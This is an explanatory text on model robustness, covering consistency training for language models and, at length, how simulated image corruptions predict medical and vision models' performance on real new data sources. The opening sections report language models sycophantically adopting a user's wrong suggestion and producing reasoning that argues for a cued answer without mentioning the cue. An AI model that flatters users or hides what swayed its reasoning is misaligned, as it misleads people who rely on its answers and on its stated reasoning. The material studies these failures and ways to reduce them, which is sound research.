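If x′ is the prompt with the cue and y is the original model's answer to the clean prompt, the loss is

L = −log P(y | x′)

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives this loss in a general form, summed over several altered prompts. If the model gives answer A a probability of 0.2 after the cue, the loss is 1.61, and raising the probability to 0.9 reduces it to 0.11.

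This training doesn't require anyone to know that nitrogen is the correct answer, so if the model had answered "oxygen" to the plain question, training would have reinforced the mistake. It can strengthen habits in the same way. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that the training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced this form of training and applied it to GPT-3.5. They had the model reason step by step before answering. A model swayed by a cue seldom mentions it, and instead produces an argument for the suggested answer, which can mislead a reader who checks the reasoning. In the training prompts, the user suggested a randomly chosen option, in many slightly different wordings and in varying positions.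 For most cues, the measure was the biased reasoning rate:

rate = share giving a certain wrong answer with the cue − share giving it without

A control model was trained on its own answers to clean prompts. The table gives some of the rates, in per cent, on tasks not included in the training. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, the rate is how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
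|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average rate on the eight untrained cues fell by 37%. Some of this came from further training on the model's own answers, which the control also received, so the reduction compared with the control was about 29%. As with image corruptions, training helped more in some cases than in others. Chua and colleagues suggest that the order of options was difficult because the prompt contains no extra text to ignore. Variety in training helped. When the model was trained on only one wording of the suggestion, the rate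 on untrained cues fell by just 20%.

Learning to ignore suggestions did not make the model less sensitive to paraphrase. Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten wordings and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if all ten agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two options. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after, both for this model and for the control. A developer who needs a model to tolerate both suggestions and paraphrases should therefore train and test for each.

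### Training on outputs or on activations

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared this method with one that works inside the network. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained the activations, the numbers that each layer computes, to stay the same when a cue is added. Let h(x′) be the activations of the model in training for the prompt with the cue, and h₀(x) those of the original model for the clean prompt. The loss is the average over layers and text positions of

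‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

The average covers only the text after the cue, where the two prompts match word for word. Training on every position had been unstable.

An experiment without training suggested that this could work. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the suggested answer on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the share only to 65%.

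They then added a user's preference for a wrong answer to each training question and trained five models with each method. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Before | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
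| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

The two methods did about equally well on the four Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model, output training gained about 3 points, and the small gain from activation training was within the margin of error. But Flash had less room to improve. It answered 90.3% of the plain questions correctly, and if its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one about 3% of the time by chance. So it probably followed the user on roughly 11% of questions before training and 7 or 8% after output training. Irpan and colleagues switched off its extended reasoning, which could also have affected the result.

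Neither method changed accuracy on plain questions by more than 2.5 points. But training Flash on answers from the older GPT-3.5 lowered it from 90.3% to 66.4%, which shows the value of using the model's own answers as targets. Both methods also made the models more resistant to disguised harmful requests, and output training generally had the larger effect.

Output training and activation training seem to change a network in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, output training moved the activations for clean and cued prompts further apart, and activation training barely reduced the output loss. Both methods may leave in place the mechanism by which a cue affects the answer. Gupta and colleagues studied a few attention heads that carry the cue's influence to the answer. Attention heads are the parts of a network that pass information between positions in a text. After consistency training, resetting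 these heads to their values without the cue still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors.

### Cues that a model should heed

A model should ignore a user's guess only if the guess carries no information. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and the user says B. If such users are right half the time when choosing between two options, the probability of B should stay at 0.4. If they are right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.73, and the model should change its answer. Training the model to ignore every guess would then make it excessively invariant.

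Gupta and colleagues tested for this with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared output and activation training with two other methods, one that keeps the network's attention patterns constant and one that rewards the model for choosing the suggested option equally often with and without the cue. They measured how often a wrong suggestion changed an originally correct answer to the suggested one, and how often a correct suggestion led the model to correct an originally wrong answer. Training that taught a model to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones would greatly reduce the first rate and largely preserve the second.

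Correct suggestions lost slightly more influence than wrong ones, 1.10 to 1.32 times as much in Gemma and 1.24 to 1.36 times as much in Llama. The exception was output training in Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because the training hardly reduced the influence of wrong suggestions. In a stricter comparison that used the same questions for both kinds of suggestion, the two lost about the same amount of influence.

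Much of this is explained by the training objective, which a model can minimise by ignoring the cue. About 80% of the training suggestions were wrong. Even for the 239 questions with a correct suggestion, the target was the model's own answer to the plain question, and Gemma's answer disagreed with the suggestion on 144 of them. Gupta and colleagues also tried correcting the targets with the answer key. This preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions but weakened resistance to wrong ones, and the ratio in Gemma was still 1.06.

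The cue's position also mattered. Every training cue came before the question, and when the same cues came at the end of the prompt, activation and attention training removed less than a tenth of the harm from wrong suggestions. Training with cues at four positions extended the effect of output training to the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved the effect at the beginning.

One of the trained Gemma models also chose option D for 54% of the plain questions. A model that favours D will often reject suggestions of A, B or C because of that preference rather than any judgement about the answer. An analyst should check how often a model gives each letter without a cue before concluding that it resists cues.

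The suggestions in this experiment came without reasons, so the results do not directly show how a trained model responds to a correction backed by evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite other work in which suppressing sycophancy made models worse at changing their answers for good reasons. Chua and colleagues also saw a side effect on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on these tasks, in which the text to be repeated resembled what the model had learned to disregard.

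Gupta and colleagues describe a more promising approach from other work, which is to make the suggestion correct half the time in training and reward only correct answers. Models trained this way kept their performance when the suggestion was right. However, this approach requires an answer key, and the main convenience of consistency training is that it doesn't.

Gupta and colleagues recommend that developers test each question with both wrong and correct cues, and in new positions, whichever method they use. An analyst can also test corrections supported by evidence. For example, if a user points out that the dose in a question should have been in micrograms, not milligrams, the model's answer ought to change.

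## Whether simulated changes predict performance on a real new source

Analysts choose the type and strength of each change in a sensitivity curve. A new hospital has a different scanner, patients and working habits all at once, and nobody has a list of how these change the images. Premise 2 of the argument for reuse is that the new source differs from the old one mainly by the tested transformations and within the tolerated range. Premise 4 is that no remaining difference pushes performance below the requirement. Researchers can test both premises by running the same models on simulated changes and on data from a different real source.

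### Photographs under simulated and natural shifts

An early large comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), found little connection between performance under simulated changes and performance on a real new source. It tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Many of the conditions were simulated, such as noise, blur and artificial fog. Seven were natural shifts, which used unaltered images. Four of these were separately collected test sets, including ImageNetV2, which repeats the procedure used to collect the original ImageNet photographs. Two measured whether predictions stayed correct across neighbouring video frames, and one contained photographs that an older network had misclassified.

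Classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually more accurate on shifted ones too. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models to fit a curve β, which predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on ordinary ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy expected of a standard model that does equally well on ordinary images. Suppose that standard models that score 80% on ordinary photographs typically score 68% on a new set, and those that score 90% typically score 79%. A model that scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 71% on the new set has an effective robustness of 3 points. A model that scores 90% and 79% has an effective robustness of zero, but it would still give a user better results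 on the new set.

Effective robustness to simulated corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Most methods for making classifiers robust, including special augmentation, brought little or no improvement on the natural shifts. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but at best it cut the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. The network with this smaller loss was trained on a Google collection of 300 million images, but another network trained on the same collection gained no effective robustness.

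Averaging over many corruptions may hide a few informative ones. Performance on images with brightness changes or Gaussian blur tracked performance on the separately collected test sets more closely than it did for other corruptions. However, models trained on brightness changes or blur were not much more robust on those sets, so a corruption that helps compare models may not help as augmentation.

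The change from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 is also hard to simulate, because nobody can list exactly how the new photographs differ from the originals. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) collects real images with known differences from the training data. The table gives error rates for a standard network and the same network trained with AugMix augmentation.

| Test images | Standard training | AugMix |
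|---|---|---|
| Photographs from 200 ImageNet classes | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions of the same classes | 63.9% | 58.9% |
| North American storefronts, 2019, new camera | 27.2% | 26.6% |
| North American storefronts, 2019, older camera | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| North American storefronts, 2017, new camera | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| French storefronts, 2019, new camera | 56.7% | 55.4% |

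Augmentation clearly helped on the renditions, where the texture changes but the shape remains. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment lowered that error further, to 53.2%. Switching to the older camera did little harm even without augmentation. The error rate doubled on French storefronts with or without augmentation, probably because the buildings and shop designs look different, and no standard transformation reproduces those differences.

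The result for clothing photographs was more surprising, because the shifts, which included zoom, viewpoint, garment size and how much of the garment was hidden, look easier to imitate. A standard network's mean average precision, a score for finding every kind of garment in an image, fell from 77.6 to 55.1. AugMix raised both numbers (to 80.4 and 57.3) but didn't narrow the gap. A transformation can resemble a real change and still miss most of what makes it difficult. Deleting random rectangles from the training images imitates a partly hidden garment, but it raised the score on heavily hidden garments only from 41.2 to 42.6.

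Simulated changes predicted real performance most clearly for blur. Hendrycks and colleagues gathered 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken, and every method that helped against simulated corruptions also helped on these photographs.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also report that combining DeepAugment and AugMix gives 11.2 points of effective robustness on the renditions. Simulated changes seem informative when the real change affects texture or sharpness, and much less so when it affects what is in the picture.

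### Choosing corruptions that track real shifts

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for the set of corruptions that best tracks natural shifts. They first measured how much training on one corruption helps with another. Let R₁(m) and R₂(m) be the shares of its ordinary accuracy that network m keeps under corruptions 1 and 2. Network m₀ learned from clean images, m₁ from images with corruption 1, and m₂ from images with corruption 2. The overlap of the two corruptions is

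½ · [(R₂(m₁) − R₂(m₀)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(m₀)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(m₀)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(m₀))]

with negative values counted as zero. Suppose that under blur, a network trained on clean images keeps 50% of its accuracy, one trained on noise keeps 70% and one trained on blur keeps 90%. Noise training has delivered half of the possible gain, so the first ratio is 0.5. If blur training delivers 30% of the possible gain under noise, the overlap is 0.4.

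Laugros and colleagues used these scores to sort 40 corruptions into six groups, such as blurs, spatial changes and lighting changes. They then built thousands of test sets and measured how closely 21 models' accuracy losses on each set correlated with their losses on five natural shifts. The average correlation was 0.67 for sets of six corruptions from two groups and 0.72 for sets with one corruption from each of the six groups. With three corruptions from each group, it was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C. An analyst who can run only a few tests therefore learns more from different kinds of change than from several kinds of noise.

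For ImageNetV2, however, ImageNet-C was the better guide, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.79. That is much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, and much of the difference probably comes from how each study measured robustness. Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy, whereas Taori and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy before calculating their correlation. The raw loss may be smaller for more accurate models on both simulated and natural shifts. Laugros and colleagues state that their models have comparable accuracy on ordinary images, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt trained on extra data.

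More recent evidence from segmentation is favourable. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks on images with simulated corruptions and on street scenes photographed in real bad weather, and found that the average scores were strongly correlated. Small differences may still not carry over, since Zheng and colleagues' sensitivity-guided training improved scores on simulated corruptions but not on real weather.

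Even if simulated and real scores were perfectly correlated, the hospital could not tell from the simulated scores alone whether a network would perform well enough on its new scanner. Suppose three networks score 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88 under simulated changes and 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 on the new scanner. The best network is the same in both cases, but all three meet a requirement of 0.85 in simulation and miss it on the scanner.

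### Recent models

Many tests of newer medical models use only simulated changes. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) tested the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, on spleen segmentation in 1,051 slices from 41 CT scans. Ten conditions imitated differences between scanners by changing noise, blur, contrast, gamma and resolution. The mean Dice score changed by less than 0.01 in every condition. This is good evidence that SAM tolerates moderate changes of these kinds on average, though gains on some slices may have cancelled losses on others. The result does not show how SAM performs on images from a second real scanner.

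General-purpose corruptions can also leave out changes that matter in medicine. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 40 kinds of perturbation to images from eight medical imaging techniques. Nine of the 15 perturbations that most damaged segmentation were specific to medicine. This 60% share is lower than the 70% share of medical perturbations in the full set, although *MedFM-Robust* describes their effect as disproportionate. When models answered questions about medical images, general-purpose models were more accurate than medical ones, but one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost 54% under perturbation, while the medical models lost less than 20%.

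*CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking of classifiers can change as a shift gets stronger, and that an average over all strengths hides this. A hospital should therefore compare models at the strength of shift it expects. *CNS-Bench* also reports that a standard classifier fine-tuned on equal parts of synthetic and ImageNet images did better on a real shifted dataset, with no significant loss on ordinary photographs.

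*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) uses two kinds of test on pathology models, which are trained on large collections of tissue images. The first test alters the images. The models tolerated blur, rotation, cropping and zoom best, while smaller models did worse when the pixels or the staining changed. The second test compares results on a random split of the data with results on a split chosen to make the training and test images differ. A model that does well on the first test may still lose accuracy on the second.

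*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models did well on datasets with controlled shifts but were often of limited help on datasets with real shifts, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The gap between controlled and real shifts that Taori and colleagues described in 2020 therefore persists with larger models.

### SynthSeg

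The best evidence that simulation can prepare a network for real new sources comes from brain scans. An MR scanner can record the same brain in several contrasts. For example, the fluid around the brain is dark in T1-weighted images and bright in T2-weighted images, and a network trained on one contrast usually fails on the other. In *SynthSeg*, Billot, Greve and colleagues (2023) trained a network to outline brain structures in any contrast using only simulated scans. They used domain randomisation, varying the simulated images so widely, even beyond realism, that real images should fall within the range.

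Each training image comes from a generator:

1. The program picks a label map, a three-dimensional mask that assigns every point of a brain to a structure. It rotates, scales, shears and bends the map at random.
2. For each structure k, it draws a mean brightness μₖ between 0 and 255 and a standard deviation σₖ between 0 and 35. It fills the structure with random values from the normal distribution N(μₖ, σₖ²).
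3. It adds smooth, uneven shading and skews the brightness values by a random amount.
4. It blurs the image and lowers its resolution in a random direction, to imitate thick or widely spaced slices, and then resamples it to a 1 mm grid.
5. The network learns to recover the deformed label map from the image.

Fluid may be brighter than brain tissue in one image and darker in the next, so the network cannot rely on a fixed brightness for each structure. Because the program makes the image from the label map, the map fits the image exactly, even if it outlined the original patient's anatomy poorly. Billot and colleagues could therefore add 1,000 automatically produced maps to 20 drawn by experts.

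SynthSeg was compared with five other approaches. Two were supervised networks. The first had the same architecture as SynthSeg and was trained on real T1 scans with augmentation. The second, nnU-Net, automatically adjusts its architecture and augmentation to suit the training scans. Two others were adaptation methods. TTA adjusts a small part of a network to the new scans, and SIFA trains with unlabelled images from the new source. The fifth, SAMSEG, needs no training and instead fits a statistical model to each scan, which takes about 15 minutes. The table below gives mean Dice scores and omits nnU-Net, which never scored higher than the first supervised network.

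| Test scans | Subjects | Supervised | TTA | SIFA | SAMSEG | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, from a training collection | 15 | 0.91 | – | – | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| T1, from seven other collections | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| T2 | 15 | – | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Sequence for deep brain stimulation | 15 | – | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Proton density | 8 | – | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
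| FLAIR, 5 mm slices | 2,393 | – | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| CT, 3 mm slices | 6 | – | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The supervised network did better on scans like those it was trained on. Everywhere else in the table, SynthSeg had the highest score or tied for it, and its lead over the adaptation methods was largest on CT. SynthSeg's score fell by an average of only 3.8 points out of 100 as the spacing between slices grew from 1 to 7 mm. Supervised networks retrained for each spacing still scored higher on the kind of scan they were trained on, but their advantage almost disappeared at 7 mm.

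When Billot and colleagues retrained SynthSeg on more realistic images, which imitated each target's contrast and resolution, the retrained versions scored 2.6 points lower on average than the single version trained on widely randomised images. They suggest that wide randomisation makes up for errors in the simulation, such as the assumption that brightness within a structure follows a normal distribution.

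Such broad training could have made the network too invariant, so that it ignored disease as well as contrast. Billot and colleagues checked this on 50 people with Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks the hippocampus, and 50 without it. They measured Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average hippocampal volumes divided by their pooled standard deviation. FreeSurfer, a standard program, gave 1.38 on sharp T1 scans. SynthSeg gave 1.40 on the same scans and 1.24 on FLAIR scans with 5 mm slices. SAMSEG gave 0.53 on those FLAIR scans. SynthSeg had therefore remained sensitive to the anatomy.

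The method also worked on heart scans. A new version trained on 13 label maps from MR scans was tested on 20 CT scans, where it reached Dice scores of 0.89 for the left ventricle, 0.85 for its muscle and 0.88 for the right ventricle.

A hospital that required a Dice score of 0.85 would still reject SynthSeg for FLAIR and CT. The CT result comes from six people, and some of the other sources were not wholly new. Billot and colleagues used three subjects from the T2 and deep-brain-stimulation collection to select the network and tune the generator, and the FLAIR scans came from the same Alzheimer's project as about half of the label maps. Most of the reference masks came from FreeSurfer, whose Dice scores are about 0.85 to 0.88, so they treat all scores above 0.85 as equally good. They did not train supervised networks on labelled T2, FLAIR or CT scans, so the results do not rule out a benefit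 from retraining on them. They left tests on tumours to future work.

*Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis* presents a successor, SynthSeg+, which copes better with artefacts in everyday clinical scans. Its developers evaluated it on more than 15,000 such scans and added automatic failure detection, which is sensible because broad randomisation does not prevent every failure. *Synthetic data in generalizable, learning-based neuroimaging* describes how the original approach is also used to align scans and sharpen their resolution, and *MICAFlow*, a program that prepares brain scans for analysis, runs SynthSeg on several MR contrasts.

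SynthSeg is an unusually favorable case for reuse without retraining, because a change of MR contrast alters the brightness of each tissue but not the anatomy or the correct outline. Its generator also varies contrast and resolution so broadly that images from a new scanner are likely to fall within its range.

### A stress test of melanoma classifiers

A model can do well on an ordinary test and still make errors when the test images are altered. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. The networks matched or exceeded dermatologists on standard benchmarks. Young and colleagues then rotated and mirrored the test images and changed their brightness and contrast. Across the test sets, these changes led to wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions.

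The predicted probability of melanoma changed by a median of only 1.4 percentage points. But a decision depends on whether the probability crosses a threshold, which was 20.9% for one set of photographs from a remote dermatology service. At that threshold, a fall from 21.5% to 20.1% turns a positive result into a negative one. The prediction flipped for 16 of the 101 lesions in that set. Transformations of this kind are common in augmentation, so using them in training does not guarantee stable decisions.

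The network was less consistent across real repeat photographs than under simulated changes. The service had taken several pictures of 79 lesions, and for 24 of them (30%) the network gave a positive result on one picture and a negative result on another. This percentage and the one for simulated changes come from different groups of lesions, so they are not strictly comparable, but the simulated changes seem to have understated the variation within a single clinic.

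The network was also overconfident. On the same set, its confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but it was right only 77.2% of the time. Rotating images of moles and melanomas could not have revealed how it handles other skin conditions. When Young and colleagues showed it two conditions absent from its training data, it was about as confident in calling them melanoma as it was for real melanomas.

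Radiology models also often perform worse on outside data. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review in which performance declined in 81% of published external validations. In about a quarter, AUC fell by at least 0.10. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Combined changes

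Repeat photographs can differ in angle, distance, light and focus at the same time, and a model that handles each change alone may fail when they occur together. The simplest reason is that the losses add up. Suppose the heart network scores 0.90 on an unaltered scan, and tilt and low contrast each lower the score by 0.04. It scores 0.86 under either change alone, which meets a requirement of 0.85, but 0.82 under both, which does not.

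Testing each change separately may show no loss in a classifier's accuracy, even if the changes together cause errors. If the logit of the correct class leads by 3, and tilt and noise each reduce the lead by 2, the classifier is still right with either change alone but wrong with both together. The network may also use one cue to make up for the loss of another. For example, it might find the heart by its position when the scan is dark and by its brightness when the heart is off-centre, but a dark, off-centre scan removes both cues.

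Some changes multiply each other's effects within the image. Suppose heart muscle and blood differ in brightness by 40 units and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a ratio of 4. Halving the contrast or doubling the noise alone reduces the ratio to 2. Doing both reduces it to 1, and the edge of the muscle becomes hard to find.

Three mild changes applied in succession were enough to make Volpi and Murino's digit classifiers fail, and *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* found that performance generally fell as the number of shifts grew.

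Analysts who simulate combinations of changes also have to decide how often those changes occur together. Grand Challenge's *Image variations* describes a sensitivity test for models that outline the aorta in CT scans. The test draws rotation angles from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, moves the patient by up to 2 mm, and adds noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.03. It also raises the brightness of the vessels to a random power, usually between about 0.9 and 1.1. A hospital can compare these ranges with its own scans.

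However, the distribution of each change alone does not show how often the changes occur together. Suppose 5% of a hospital's scans are badly tilted and 5% are very noisy. If the two faults are independent, only 0.25% of scans have both. If the same restless patients cause both, the share could be as high as 5%. Scher and Trügler acknowledge that the disturbances that occur in use may differ from those an analyst has modelled.

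### Differences that transformations cannot imitate

Testing every combination of tilt, noise and contrast would still leave out some differences between hospitals, such as the patients they see. SynthSeg trains on artificial images made from label maps that its generator bends at random. This bending did not reproduce the shrunken brains of some older people, so the network needed real examples of such anatomy. Billot and colleagues found that adding the automatic label maps, many of which came from older or ill people, raised the average Dice score by 4.7 points in the 30 test subjects with the largest fluid-filled spaces relative to skull size.

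Rare subgroups can become common at a new hospital. Suppose a network scores 0.92 on most hearts and 0.60 on hearts with a certain birth defect. If 2% of the patients at the old hospital have the defect, its average score there is 0.91. At a specialist clinic where 20% have it, the average is 0.86, although the network performs as before on each group. Testing the network on rotated and darkened scans from the old hospital would not predict the drop.

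A different labelling rule limits the score a network can reach, however well it tolerates noise or tilt. Suppose the network outlines a structure perfectly by the old rule, and the new hospital's rule adds a border that increases the area by 15%. For every 100 pixels in the network's mask, the expert's mask has 115, so the Dice score cannot exceed 2 × 100 / (100 + 115) = 0.93. In a thin structure, the same border might add 50%, which lowers the limit to 0.80.

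The hardest differences to anticipate involve shortcuts, which are features that predict the label at one site for reasons unrelated to the disease. Suppose a network learns from equal numbers of cancerous and benign tissue slides. Centre A supplied 80% of the cancerous slides, centre B supplied 80% of the benign ones, and the two centres stain tissue differently. The network can reach 80% accuracy from the stain alone. It would then classify every slide as cancerous at a third centre whose stain resembles centre A's. Rotating or cropping the slides does not change the stain, so the sensitivity curve stays flat. Changing the stain might expose the problem, but the analyst would first have to suspect it.

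*Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes research in which many current pathology models encoded the traces of a medical centre more strongly than the relevant biology. A classifier built on such a model could easily use those traces, though this finding does not prove that it will. Using a larger model does not necessarily prevent this, since the compact model H0-mini was more robust to differences in staining and scanning than larger ones.

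*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* found that shortcuts reduced performance more than other shifts, even several combined. The controlled experiments were extreme, with only 1% of examples contradicting the shortcut. A hospital's training data will often contain more exceptions, which makes a network more likely to learn to recognize the disease itself.

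## Checking the model on data from the new source

Simulated changes may leave out whatever makes the hospital's scans different, so the hospital also has to test the network on its own scans. Most of these have no expert outlines, but running the network on them takes almost no effort and may expose a gross failure before an expert spends time drawing outlines. To show that the network meets the requirement, the hospital needs a sample of scans with expert outlines.

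### Testing for a difference between two datasets

An analyst can test whether two sets of unlabelled images are likely to come from the same distribution. Statistical tests lose power on data with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of condensing each image into a few numbers beforehand. The best method overall used the outputs of the classifier itself:

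1. Run the classifier on old images that it did not see in training and on images from the new source. Each image gives one probability per class.
2. For each class, find the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. This is the statistic of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
3. Convert each gap into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution.
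4. Report a shift if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K, where K is the number of classes. Dividing by K keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5% or less.

In symbols, the gap is

Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of images with a probability of at most z. If 20% of the old chest X-rays and 45% of the new ones receive a pneumonia probability of at most 0.3, the gap at that point is 0.25.

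A segmentation network does not give one probability per scan, but an analyst could compare other quantities, such as the predicted volume of the ventricle. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes CheXstray, a monitoring system for X-rays that compares model outputs, image features and the technical data stored with each image.

A model can remain accurate even when a test detects a shift in its data. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from angles of 0 to 175 degrees and evaluated it on angles of 180 to 355 degrees. The test correctly detected a shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test also detected a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the 6s lean slightly differently. With enough images, a test of this kind can detect very small differences, so a hospital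 with thousands of scans from a different scanner should expect a positive result whether or not the shift affects the network's performance.

The test can also miss a harmful shift. Across a range of simulated shifts, Rabanser and colleagues detected 47% with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. When they altered only 10% of the new images, the detection rate with 100 images was 25%. When they removed some or all examples of one class, a form of prevalence shift, 93% of tests with 200 images missed the change. No test on unlabelled data can detect a changed labelling rule, because the scans and the network's outputs stay the same.

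To judge whether a detected shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. An expert then labels the images that this classifier most confidently assigns to the new source, and the analyst measures the original model's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking every image. However, the selected images are the least like the old ones, so the model's accuracy on them may be lower than its accuracy on the new source as a whole.

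### Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels

Several methods go further and estimate accuracy from unlabelled images, but none can work for every kind of shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan et al., 2022) proves that accuracy on a new source can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift determine P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the image. Suppose two clinics have identical images of skin lesions, 10% of the lesions are borderline, and a classifier calls all the borderline ones benign. If one clinic grades those lesions as malignant and the other grades them as benign, the classifier's accuracy is 10 points lower at the first clinic. Any estimate based on the images, predictions and confidences would be the same for both clinics, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

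Garg and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy on the new source by using a threshold on its confidence. They take labelled images from the old source that the model did not train on, and choose a threshold t so that the share of these images with confidence above t equals the model's accuracy on them. The estimated accuracy on the new source is the share of its images with confidence above t. For example, if the model is right on 90% of the old images, t is the confidence that 90% of them exceed. If 78% of the new images exceed t, the estimate is 78%. A developer could calculate t once and publish it with the model, and the hospital would then need no old data.

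The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. The comparison method uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. Both methods use confidences that Garg and colleagues had calibrated on the old source.

| New images | Average confidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recollected and redrawn ImageNet classes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
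| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The threshold method assumes that the relationship between confidence and correctness stays the same on the new source. This assumption fails badly in the last two rows, where the classes are the same but include kinds of animal or object that were absent from the training data. The medical equivalent is a hospital whose patients have conditions absent from the training data, where the method would count many confident mistakes, like those of Young and colleagues' melanoma network, as correct.

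**Agreement between models.** Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several networks trained for the same task:

1. For every pair of networks, measure how often the two give the same answer on old images and on new ones. This needs no labels.
2. Convert these shares with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Then fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b that predicts agreement on new images from agreement on old ones.
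3. Check that the points lie close to the line.
4. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled old images and apply the same line to it:

Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_old) + b

With a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, a network that is right on 90% of old images should be right on about 80% of new ones.

Step 4 relies on a pattern that Baek and colleagues observed. On most of the datasets they tested, the line for agreement had nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. The pattern held for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier, and they leave open why. Where the points formed a line, a refined version of the method had average errors between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points.

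Step 3 is the method's main advantage, because it gives a warning without labels. On Camelyon17, a collection of cancer-tissue images in which the new images come from a different hospital, a line fitted to the points explained only 23% of the variation in agreement, compared with over 97% on datasets where the points did form a line. The refined method was off by 5.5 points on Camelyon17, and the threshold method by 11.9. Baek and colleagues conclude that their method still beats the alternatives when there is no line. That holds for the tissue images, but on wildlife photographs plain average confidence did slightly better, with an error of 4.5 points against their method's 5.0.

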